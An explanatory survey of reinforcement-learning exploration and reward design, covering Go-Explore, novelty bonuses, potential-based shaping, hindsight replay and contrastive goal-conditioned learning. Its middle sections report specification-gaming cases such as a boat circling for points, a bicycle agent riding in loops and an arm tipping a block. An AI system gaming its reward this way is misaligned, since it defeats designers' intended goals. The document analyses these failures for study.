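In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) suggest two reasons why novelty bonuses fail in hard games. The first is detachment. An agent might start each episode between two mazes, explore half of the western one, then happen to turn east and explore all of the eastern one. It has already used up the bonus on the path back to the unexplored half of the western maze, so it has no incentive to return, and its network may have forgotten the way.

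The other problem is derailment. To explore beyond a distant state, the agent must first get back to it, but the training algorithm adds random actions along the way. If the route takes 100 exact steps and each step has a 5% chance of being spoiled by a random action, the agent arrives in 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its attempts.

Go-Explore addresses both problems by keeping an archive of "cells", which are groups of similar game states, together with a route to each. It then repeats four steps:

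1. Choose a cell from the archive, for example one with few visits or one that recently led to something new.
2. Return to that cell without any random actions.
3. Explore from there at random.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, along with any better routes to old ones.

In the simplest version, two screens belong to the same cell if they look the same after the program shrinks them to 11 by 8 grey pixels with a few levels of brightness. The program can easily return to a cell by restoring a saved state of the game. Once exploration has found high-scoring routes, a second phase trains a neural network to imitate them in a game that includes randomness.

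This version averaged 43,763 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. With cells based on the player's position, room, level and keys, the average rose to 666,474, and the best run passed 18 million. The human record is about 1.3 million. These scores don't prove that detachment and derailment limited the bonus methods, because Go-Explore could also restore saved states and remove randomness from the game while it explored, which the bonus methods did not do.

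### What the scores depended on

| Method | Year | Score on *Montezuma's Revenge* | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 2015 | 0 | General method, no bonus |
| Deep Q-network with pseudo-counts | 2016 | 3,700 on average, 6,600 in the best run | Novelty bonus |
| Random network distillation | 2018 | 8,152 on average | Novelty bonus, sticky actions, about 2 billion frames |
| Go-Explore | 2019 | 43,763 on average | Restores saved states, no chance in the exploration phase |
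| Go-Explore with game knowledge | 2019 | 666,474 on average | The same, plus position, room, level and keys |
| Never Give Up and Agent57 | 2020 | About 11,000 | General methods |

The last row comes from Catacora Ocana and colleagues. Agent57, from Google DeepMind, also beat non-expert human players on all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark, which arguably matters more than its score on this game. Never Give Up multiplies a bonus for screens that are new over all of training by a bonus for screens that are new within the current episode.

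Restoring a saved state is easy in a simulator but usually impossible for a physical robot. Salimans and Chen's method also depends on restoring states. It starts each episode from a state in a human demonstration, so the agent doesn't have to find its own way there.

Sometimes an agent's score depends on a shortcut that nobody intended it to use. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to fetch a key and carry it back to a door near the start. With six lives, the pseudo-count agent learned to kill itself as soon as it had the key, because the game then put it back at the start with the key still in hand. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe an experiment in which the agent had only one life, and it never left the room. The screens on the way back looked almost the same as those on the way out, so they earned hardly any novelty bonus.

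### Do bonuses help in other games?

Researchers often compared novelty bonuses even though the agents using them had different learning algorithms and training times. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) instead trained the same agent, Rainbow, for 200 million frames with each bonus. They tuned the bonuses only on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

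In that game, all the bonuses beat epsilon-greedy exploration, and pseudo-counts from 2016 did as well as the newer methods, reaching about 5,000 points. In the other five hard games, the bonuses and epsilon-greedy performed similarly, except in *Gravitar*, where epsilon-greedy was clearly ahead. Progress that researchers had attributed to better exploration may therefore have come from a stronger learning algorithm.

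In easier games, pseudo-counts lowered the score in every one except *Seaquest*, while curiosity and random network distillation matched epsilon-greedy. Ali Taïga and colleagues conclude that bonuses generally hurt in easy games, but their results support this only for pseudo-counts.

Their version of random network distillation also left out several of the original's techniques and trained on a tenth as many frames. Burda and colleagues' own comparison is more favourable, but it doesn't show a general improvement either. Their bonus raised the average score from 0 to 1,859 in *Venture* and from 105 to 8,666 in *Private Eye*, where the human average is 69,571. It made little difference in *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and in *Pitfall!* the agent found no positive reward with or without it.

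Novelty is an even less useful signal when each episode has a new layout. Catacora Ocana and colleagues note that every opening screen may be new, so the agent can earn a bonus without going anywhere. A bonus for novelty within the episode can help, because it falls if the agent stays where it is.

### A bonus is a second objective

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 is next to a noisy television that gives it a bonus of 0.01 per step and never becomes familiar. If the agent stays there indefinitely, its return is

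0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1.0

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at a goal 100 steps away is worth 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37. The agent earns more by watching a television that gives a novelty bonus of 0.01 per step, even if it knows exactly where the goal is. Watching would still be worth 0.63 if the episode ended after 100 steps. With no time limit, the goal is the better choice only if the bonus is below 0.0037 per step.

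The designer's task reward is correct in this example, but the agent maximises the sum of the task reward and the novelty bonus, and the best policy for that sum is to ignore the goal. Reducing β would help, but a bonus that is too small won't keep the agent exploring through a long stretch without task reward, and the designer rarely knows in advance how long that stretch is.

In many games, seeking novelty also raises the score. Burda and colleagues trained curious agents on 48 Atari games without showing them the score, and the agents with Pathak's type of curiosity still outscored random play in 75% of the games. In *Breakout*, for instance, hitting more bricks creates new patterns, and losing the last life brings back a familiar screen. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next, but nobody designs a warehouse or a chemical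 plant that way. Even in some Atari games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than random play.

Defenders of novelty bonuses reply that the bonuses fade. With Bellemare and colleagues' bonus of about 0.05/√N, a single unchanging state would give less than 0.0037 after about 180 visits, and an agent that knew about the goal would then leave for it. This argument holds if the agent can recognise places it has already visited, if the environment can't keep producing new ones, and if training continues until the bonus is small compared with the discounted task reward. A television showing static violates the second condition. To keep the scale of their bonus steady, Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of how much its return varies, which can partly offset the fading. Once their agent had collected every reward it could reliably get, it often jumped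 back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments remained rare in its experience.

A fading novelty bonus also has a drawback, because it removes the agent's incentive to return to the edge of explored territory. Ecoffet and colleagues call this detachment.

A more dependable solution is to use the bonus only for collecting experience and to train the final policy on the task reward alone. Q-learning allows this because it can learn from actions that another policy chose. Random network distillation only partly separates the bonus from the task reward, because it estimates their values separately but trains a single policy to maximise the sum. Go-Explore separates them completely, since its final network imitates routes selected for their game score. Separation works only if exploration has found the goal and gathered enough experience of the states the final policy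 will pass through. Otherwise the final policy, like an agent without a bonus, has no task reward to learn from.

### Exploring without changing the reward

The agent can also explore systematically without any bonus. SIERL, the method introduced in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, 2026), leaves the task reward unchanged. It uses Go-Explore's idea of returning before exploring, but the agent gets back by its own actions instead of restoring a saved state. At the start of each episode, SIERL gives the agent a subgoal at the edge of familiar territory. The agent switches to the real goal once it reaches the subgoal, or sometimes earlier if it comes across something new.

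SIERL finds the edge by giving each state a familiarity of N/(N + 1), where N is its number of visits, and multiplying these values along the route. A route through ten states with 9 visits each has a familiarity of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. With 99 visits each, it is 0.90. The algorithm discards subgoals that are too familiar. Among the rest, it favours those with more visits and those that seem to lie on a short path from the start to the goal, so that the agent practises reaching one place before moving on to the next.

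Sotirchos and colleagues tested SIERL in small grid worlds, including hallways where one-way tiles along the sides make mistakes hard to recover from. In their abstract, they claim that it outperforms the main alternatives at reaching the goal, but the detailed results are more modest. SIERL matched novelty bonuses in the hallways but did worse than them in a grid of four rooms. There it did about as well as hindsight relabelling, which treats the state a failed attempt reached as if it had been the goal. SIERL's clearest advantage was at reaching other, randomly chosen locations, where it beat every alternative in the two larger environments. It relies on exact visit counts, so in its present form it can't handle camera images or continuous movement, the settings that led Bellemare and colleagues to replace counts with pseudo-counts ten years earlier.

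## When do intermediate rewards help, and when do they change the goal?

A novelty bonus encourages the agent to keep exploring but doesn't indicate where the goal is. A designer who knows something about the task can provide better guidance by rewarding progress, for instance with a small bonus for each step towards the goal. This is called reward shaping, and it can greatly speed up learning. It has also produced some of the best-known failures in reinforcement learning, in which an agent collected the intermediate rewards and neglected the goal.

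### A bicycle, a boat and a block

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. They report, in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle where it drove towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

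OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect success in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

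Irpan describes a robot arm that Popov and colleagues trained in 2017 to pick up a red block and stack it on a blue one. For the lifting stage, the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. One policy learned to tip the block over, which raises that face while the block stays on the table. Popov and colleagues eventually got the arm to stack blocks.

The agents controlling the bicycle and the boat could go back and earn the same reward repeatedly. The agent controlling the arm exploited a fault in how the designers measured progress. A designer can remove any net reward for going in circles without knowing in advance which circles the agent might find, but faulty measurements are harder to deal with.

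### A bonus in the corridor

In the 20-step corridor, the wrong action sends the agent back to the start, the far end gives a reward of 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.05 for every step forward. An agent acting at random now earns the bonus on about half its steps, so it can start learning before it happens to take 20 correct actions in a row.

Without discounting, an agent that goes straight to the far end earns 20 × 0.05 + 1 = 2.0. It can earn more by walking forward for 19 steps, returning to the start on the 20th, and doing this four times. That takes 80 steps, leaving 20 to walk the full corridor and finish on step 100. In total, the agent moves forward 96 times and earns 96 × 0.05 + 1 = 5.8.

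A smaller bonus would not help in this undiscounted case, since 96 bonuses add up to more than 20 whatever their size. Discounting gives the agent some incentive to finish sooner. With γ = 0.99, the direct route becomes the best policy once the bonus is below about 0.011. But to find that threshold, the designer must know the length of the corridor and the most rewarding loop. If the bonus stayed at 0.05 and the episode had no time limit, the best policy would be never to finish.

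### Charging the agent for lost ground

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the agent receives the increase in potential as reward when it moves to a better state and loses the same amount if it returns. According to the theorem, adding F to the reward function leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

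The simplest proof adds up the extra rewards along a path. Over three steps, the discounted sum is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel. Over N steps, the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, because γᴺ shrinks to nothing. So

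shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

The agent's choices don't affect its starting state, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return from that state by the same amount. The best policy therefore remains the best and, as Klassen notes, nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

The theorem can also be proved one decision at a time. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

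Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Now define Q̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rewriting Q* on the right in terms of Q̂ gives

Q̂(s, a) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the same equation with the shaped reward in place of r, so Q̂ gives the optimal values for the shaped task. Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the same action has the highest Q̂ and the highest Q* in each state.

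In the corridor, the designer could set the potential to 0.05 times the agent's position and to zero at the far end. Without discounting, each of the first 19 steps forward then earns 0.05, but going back from position 19 to the start loses 0.95, so a round trip earns nothing. The final step loses 0.95 because the potential drops to zero, but it also brings the reward of 1. The direct route earns a total of 1, as it did before the designer added the potential.

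The table shows the returns with γ = 0.99.

| Reward function | Straight to the far end | Four returns to the start, then the far end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the far end | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| The same, plus 0.05 for each step forward | 1.74 | 3.41 |
| The same, plus the change in potential | 0.83 | 0.37 |

### The potential at the end of an episode

The proof requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends, a condition that is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. An agent that moves to one of them from a state with a potential of zero receives 1000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second. If γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent receives more for moving to the first state, even though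 the second has the higher original reward.

Setting the final state's potential to zero solves the problem because the extra reward on the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up on the way. Grześ had earlier proposed cancelling the extra reward on the last step, but this does not work because the states just before the end may also have different potentials, which then affect the agent's choice.

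Time limits need the same treatment. Suppose the corridor's designer doubles the potential to 0.1 per position and sets it to zero at the far end, but not when an episode stops at its 100-step limit. Without discounting, an agent that reaches the far end earns 1. An agent that arranges to be at position 19 on step 100 keeps a potential of 1.9, so it earns more by missing the goal. According to Grześ, the potential must be zero for the state the agent is in when the episode stops, though the same state can have its usual potential in other episodes.

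### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any extra reward without the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) changes the optimal policy for some environment and original reward function. A designer who doesn't know how the environment works therefore has to use this form to guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

Some other extra rewards are also harmless. A flat bonus of 0.01 per step in the corridor is not the difference of any potential, yet with γ = 0.99 the direct route is still best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. This larger set of changes is useful mainly to someone who already knows a lot about the task.

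### Shaping as a first guess

A potential helps more when it predicts future reward better. The ideal potential is the optimal value function V*(s), the expected return from s under the best policy. In the corridor with γ = 0.99, V* rises from 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83, at the start to 1 at the last position before the end. With V* as the potential, every step forward gives a shaped reward of 0, and every wrong action gives a negative one, from −0.008 at the start to −0.18 at position 19.

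A Q-learning agent whose estimates start at zero can then learn from a mistake immediately. Once it has tried the wrong action at some position, its estimate for that action falls below zero, so it prefers to go forward. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it makes at most one mistake per position. Without an episode limit, it therefore reaches the far end within 230 steps, like the agent that remembered which actions it had tried.

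A designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so in practice designers use an estimate. Ng and colleagues tested this in a grid where each step gives a reward of -1 and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. They estimated that the agent would move about 0.8 cells closer to the goal per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Both this potential and one half as large sped up learning.

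They also tried a task in which the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) · t

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is the estimated length of the whole route. The formula treats the route as five equal legs and assumes that the agent is halfway along the current one. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The state has to include the number of flags collected, since the agent's location doesn't show whether it has already been to flag 2.

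Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a potential acts as a first guess about the values. Take one Q-learning agent that receives the shaping reward and starts with all its estimates Q′ at zero. Another receives only the original reward, but its estimates Q start at Φ(s). At the beginning, Q(s, a) = Q′(s, a) + Φ(s). The shaped agent's error after a step is

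r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The right-hand side is the other agent's error. Given the same experience, both agents make the same corrections, so their estimates always differ by Φ(s). They also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, as epsilon-greedy and softmax agents do. This helps explain why the potential must be zero at the end of an episode, when no more reward can be earned and any other guess would be wrong.

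A bad potential is therefore a bad first guess that the agent has to unlearn. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, though the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same.

Potentials are safe because their rewards cancel over an episode, but this can also make them useless. The basic policy gradient method adjusts the policy according to the return of a whole episode. In the corridor, the potential is zero at the start and at the end, so the discounted shaping rewards in a failed episode add up to zero. The return is still zero, and the policy does not change. Potentials help algorithms that learn from individual steps through value estimates, because these algorithms can respond to a gain in potential before later steps cancel it.

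### Dead ends near the goal

Designers commonly use distance to the goal as the potential because they can often measure it. But the straight line to the goal may run through a wall. Suppose an agent is in a dead end three cells from the goal, and the route around the wall first takes it to a point eight cells from the goal. If the potential is minus the distance and there is no discounting, the agent loses 1 on each of the first five steps. It regains this loss as it approaches the goal and also earns the reward there, so the best policy is to leave the dead end.

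The theorem guarantees that leaving the dead end is optimal, but not that the agent will find this out, which it can do only by trying. To leave, an agent that explores by occasionally acting at random has to take several steps in a row that all look like mistakes, and each one makes it less inclined to take the next. The misleading breadcrumbs in Dann and colleagues' grid world had the same effect.

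Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, observed that simple distance-to-goal rewards often fail because they create local optima. Their method runs attempts in pairs with the same start and goal. It rewards each attempt for ending close to the goal and far from where its partner ended. If both attempts end in the same dead end, the agent has a reason to try somewhere else. As the agent learns to reach the goal, the objective converges to the original sparse reward. The method solved mazes and a *Minecraft* building task on which plain distance rewards and curiosity rewards failed.

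The block-stacking arm could have had a similar problem if its designers had used the height of the block's bottom face as a potential. Tipping the block would no longer have increased the total reward over an episode, but the arm might still have learned to tip it at first, because that was an easy way to raise the bottom face, and then had trouble picking up a block lying on its side.

### Correct rewards that are slow to learn from

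In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) studied how much learning speed can vary among reward functions with the same optimal policy. In a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, they generated about 10 million random reward functions, of which 5,000 made the intended policy optimal. Q-learning agents trained on those 5,000 differed greatly in how often they preferred the right action during the first 10,000 steps.

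Sowerby and colleagues then used a row of 60 states in which the agent starts at one end and has to reach the other. A reward of 1 at the goal was much harder to learn from than a penalty of 1 for every step. If all estimates start at zero, the penalty soon makes each action the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so even a simple Q-learning agent explores systematically, although the penalty doesn't indicate a direction. They cite a proof from 1993 that the time to learn can grow exponentially with the number of states under the goal reward, but only with the square of that number under the step penalty.

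Adding subgoals to this task sometimes slowed learning. With a reward of 1 at the goal and −1 everywhere else, the agent learned quickly. Sowerby and colleagues then placed a subgoal at every third state and raised the reward there from −1 to −0.7. The best policy was still to walk to the goal, but the agent learned more slowly than without the subgoals. When the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal, it learned faster.

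They explain the difference with what they call the subjective discount, the lowest discount factor at which the intended policy is still optimal. A low value means that the agent can find the right action without looking far ahead. The rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ) implies that the agent must look about 20 steps ahead with equal subgoal rewards, 13 with no subgoals, and 6 with increasing subgoal rewards. A carefully chosen reward for every state reduced the distance to little more than one step. Another equally dense reward did much worse because it left almost no difference in value between the best and second-best actions.

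These results come from small tasks and one simple algorithm. To compute the best rewards, Sowerby and colleagues needed to know how the environment works and which policy they wanted. A designer who knows both could often program the behaviour directly, so their method is better suited to explaining why a reward is slow to learn from than to designing one for a new task.

A more recent experiment with neural networks shows how badly an apparently harmless addition to the reward can affect learning. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to find an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sends the agent back, so it has to remember where the path runs. They trained five kinds of memory network, each ten times with each reward.

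| Reward | Success rate across the five networks, without a novelty bonus |
|---|---|
| 1 for success only | 14–20% |
| The same, minus 1/128 for each step off the path | 0% |
| The same as the first, plus a tiny reward for re-entering known cells | 2–7% |
| The same as the first, plus 0.1 for progress along the path | 26–75% |

According to Malegaonkar and colleagues, neither the penalty nor the reward for known cells changes the optimal policy. Yet with the penalty, every network learned to stay still, much like the *Frogger* agent that stopped trying to cross the road. Adding either of two novelty bonuses brought the success rate back up to between 13% and 59%. The progress reward gave the highest success rates of the four rewards in the table, but computing it requires the location of the invisible path, which comes from the simulator.

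### How much a good hint can save

If shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, it can help only by reducing the amount of experience the agent needs. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) worked out when that reduction is large. They start from an algorithm that explores with count-based bonuses and give it a rough estimate of the optimal value function, which must be correct to within a constant factor. The algorithm uses the estimate to shrink the bonus in unpromising states and to cap the values it expects there.

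Without an estimate of which regions could contain a good route, an agent has to visit every part of the environment often enough to rule it out. The estimate lets it neglect the other regions, so the experience it needs depends mainly on the states that remain. The reduction is larger when the estimate rules out more of the environment. Because the estimate guides exploration and does not become a lasting part of the objective, the agent can still learn the optimal policy for the original task.

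The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the hint. In the dead-end example, the cells next to the wall are almost at the goal when judged by distance, but the true route from there is long. An estimate can also be too low along the route the agent needs to take, in which case the algorithm may neglect states it should explore.

### Using the hint and then removing it

Sometimes an agent can learn from the sparse reward anyway, and shaping only saves time. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to turn a crystal until one of its symmetry axes lines up with an X-ray beam. The agent sees only the pattern of spots that the X-rays produce. With dₜ as the angle to the nearest target after t moves, its reward for each move is

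R = 100(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ)/(d₀√t)

It receives another 100 if it comes within five degrees of the target in at most 50 moves.

Without √t and discounting, this reward would be a change in potential, and the rewards for moving away and back would cancel out. The √t makes early progress worth more, which gives the agent a reason to go straight to the target. If a crystal starts 90 degrees off and each move corrects 10 degrees, nine correct moves earn about 52 points for progress. If the agent's second move is in the wrong direction and it then corrects it, the total drops to about 43.

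For comparison, Oppliger and colleagues trained agents with −1 per move and 100 at the target. These agents learned more slowly but performed just as well by the end of training. They were tested only on cubic crystals, which have several equivalent targets, so an untrained agent probably reached one fairly often. In the original corridor, slower learning would mean millions of steps before the first reward.

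When the sparse reward is too hard to find at first, designers can train on a dense reward and then switch to the sparse one. *AlphaCNOT* (Cossio, Lizzio Bosco and colleagues, 2026) did this for quantum circuits. Its agent looks for the shortest sequence of CNOT gates, error-prone operations on two quantum bits, that has the same effect as a given circuit. The circuit is represented as a square table of zeros and ones, and each gate changes one row. The agent succeeds when the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

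A reward of 1 for finishing the table specifies the goal, but Cossio and colleagues expected that an untrained agent would never earn it. They therefore began with a reward based on how many entries were still wrong. With this reward, the agent may learn to reduce the number of wrong entries at every step, even when a shorter solution requires increasing it for a while. Once the agent could solve the task, they switched to the sparse reward of 1 for the second half of training.

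On circuits with five quantum bits, agents that kept the dense reward throughout needed 8.42 gates on average when they had one attempt per circuit. Those that switched needed 8.16, and the true minimum was 8.01. With six quantum bits, the switch reduced the average from 12.07 to 11.50, compared with a minimum of 10.64. But with eight quantum bits and the best of 100 attempts, the agents that kept the dense reward did slightly better, with 20.11 gates against 20.62.

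For circuits in which only some pairs of quantum bits can interact, Cossio and colleagues switched rewards after 80% of training, and the solutions then became 9% to 15% shorter. Some of that improvement may have come from the additional training, since they did not train a comparison group on the dense reward alone. The five- and six-bit results are better evidence that switching helps because both groups trained for the same number of steps.

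## Can the agent be given the goal itself instead of a designed reward?

To shape a reward, a designer has to know how to measure progress. It is often much easier to describe the result, such as a box's final position, and check whether the agent has achieved it. Goal-conditioned learning needs little more than this description and check. The policy takes the goal description and the current state as inputs, and trains on many different goals.

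*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives each goal g a success test, which is 1 if a state satisfies the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The policy π(a|s, g) and the value function Q(s, a, g) both take the goal as an input. After each step, the agent receives a reward of −1 if the test fails and 0 if it succeeds. A goal can specify the whole state or only part of it. For example, "the box is at this position" doesn't restrict where the robot arm is.

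The agent still has a reward function, since a yes-or-no test of whether it reached the goal is a sparse reward. But the same simple rule applies to every goal, so an attempt at one goal can teach the agent something about another.

### Turning failures into successes

Andrychowicz and colleagues compare their method to learning from a missed shot in hockey. If the puck passes to the right of the net, the player has still learned how to score in a net placed further to the right. Hindsight experience replay applies this idea to stored experience:

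1. Choose a goal and let the agent try to reach it.
2. Store every step of the attempt with that goal and the resulting reward.
3. Store the same steps again with a different goal, one that the agent did reach during the attempt, and recompute the rewards.
4. Train the agent on a mixture of both kinds of record.

Changing the goal afterwards is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. This change only works if the training algorithm can learn from actions chosen for a different goal, as Q-learning can.

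Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has n steps to turn a random starting row into a random target row. Suppose n is 4, the row starts at 0000 and the target is 1011. The agent flips bits 1, 2, 1 and 4 and ends at 0101.

| Row before | Bit flipped | Row after | Reward with the goal 1011 | Reward with the goal 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
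| 0000 | 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 1000 | 2 | 1100 | −1 | −1 |
| 1100 | 1 | 0100 | −1 | −1 |
| 0100 | 4 | 0101 | −1 | 0 |

Every reward is the same under the original goal, so the agent can't learn which flips are good. Replacing that goal with 0101 makes the last flip a success, and Q-learning can then pass its value back to earlier rows.

The agent still has to get from this to 1011, a row it has never reached. If it kept a separate table entry for every combination of row, action and goal, the attempt would not change the entries for 1011. A neural network can generalise, because flipping a bit that differs from the target works for every goal. Hindsight replay therefore depends on goals being similar enough for what the agent learns about one to apply to others.

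With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, and an agent acting at random would hit the target in at most one episode in 27 billion. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that novelty bonuses would not help, because the agent already sees many different rows and there are too many to visit them all. In their experiment, a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network) solved the task only up to 13 bits. With hindsight replay, it easily solved the task up to 50 bits.

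They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, to hit a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, and to pick up a box and hold it in the air. The standard algorithm learned none of the three tasks, and adding a count-based novelty bonus led to some progress, but only on the sliding task. With hindsight replay, the same algorithm learned all three almost perfectly. The best results came from replaying each step with four or eight goals that the agent reached later in the same episode. With more than eight, performance fell because too few of the replayed steps kept their original goals.

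Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the success test with rewards based on the distance between the object and its target. None of the versions they tried worked on any task, with or without hindsight replay. In some runs, the agent learned not to touch the object, since pushing it in the wrong direction reduced its reward. They acknowledge that successful shaped rewards for such tasks are usually more elaborate than theirs.

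On a real robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five attempts. It had trained on exact box positions but now received estimates from a camera. After retraining in simulation with random errors of about a centimetre added to the positions, it succeeded in all five.

### Learning which states follow which

Hindsight replay can only use goals the agent has reached. If a robot arm never touches a peg, every relabelled goal has the peg lying where it started, and the agent learns nothing about moving it. The agent still needs some way to reach states where the peg has moved.

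*A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) describes an unexpectedly simple way to give an agent the goal itself. It uses contrastive reinforcement learning, an existing method that trains the agent to recognise which states tend to follow which actions. One network turns a state and action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and another turns a possible future state into a list of the same length, ψ(g). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score, φ(s, a)·ψ(g).

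For each stored step, the algorithm picks a state g⁺ that came later in the same episode and mixes it with states from elsewhere. It then adjusts both networks to increase

log [exp(φ(s, a)·ψ(g⁺)) / Σ exp(φ(s, a)·ψ(gⱼ))]

where the sum runs over all the candidates, including g⁺. The fraction is the probability the networks assign to the correct candidate. If the true future state scores 2 and three others score 0, that probability is 0.71, and training pushes it towards 1. The algorithm chooses at random how far ahead to look, with an average of 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 if γ = 0.99.

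After training, the score approximates

log Q(s, a, g) − log ρ(g)

where ρ(g) measures how often g turns up in general. The second term is the same for every action, so the action with the highest score is the one most likely to lead to the goal. Training requires no reward and not even a success test. Formally, though, the objective is the same as a reward of 1 at the goal when the states can be listed, so the agent is still solving the original sparse-reward problem.

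### One hard goal

Researchers who use contrastive learning usually have the agent practise on goals of varying difficulty. Liu and colleagues instead gave their agent the single hard goal in every episode. They expected this to fail, because the scores for a goal the agent has never reached should be meaningless and nothing in the algorithm explicitly rewards exploration.

They tested it in a spiral maze and on three tasks with a simulated robot arm. To check that the tasks were hard, they first let an agent act at random, and it never succeeded.

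| Task | Random episodes, none successful | Average number of attempts before the first success with one hard goal |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

In all four tasks, this agent succeeded more often than one trained on a human-designed range of easy, medium and hard goals. It also did better than Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, whether Soft Actor-Critic used a sparse reward, a sparse reward with hindsight replay, or a dense reward written for the task. With the dense reward, Soft Actor-Critic rarely reached the goal even though its return rose throughout training. A method that generates its own halfway goals made progress only in the maze.

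Well before its first success, the robot learned to move its hand, then to nudge the object, and then to pick it up. Some of its behaviour, such as punching the lid to flip it over, had no obvious connection to the goal. Once it reached the goal reliably, it explored less.

Liu and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they ruled out some possibilities. The agent did worse when the policy update used only the hard goal instead of many goals from stored experience, so it was not succeeding by specialising in one goal. Exploration also stopped being effective when a single network computed the score from the state, action and goal together. They concluded that the two learned representations, φ and ψ, were probably driving exploration, but they did not know how.

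### Why the agent explores

Two of the researchers later worked with others on an explanation. According to Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, the policy behaves as if every state carried a reward of

ψ(s)·ψ(g)

which measures how similar the state's representation is to the goal's. At the beginning, the representations are all nearly the same, so every state resembles the goal. The agent goes to some of these states and doesn't find the goal there. Contrastive training must now tell the visited states apart, and whatever they all share with the goal is no help in doing so. That shared part shrinks, the visited states stop resembling the goal, and places the agent hasn't been become more attractive. Once the agent does reach the goal, the states on the way there become similar to it, and the agent keeps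 to that path.

This resembles Sowerby and colleagues' penalty for every step, which made actions the agent had tried look worse than those it hadn't. Here, though, the designer doesn't have to choose the size of a bonus or penalty.

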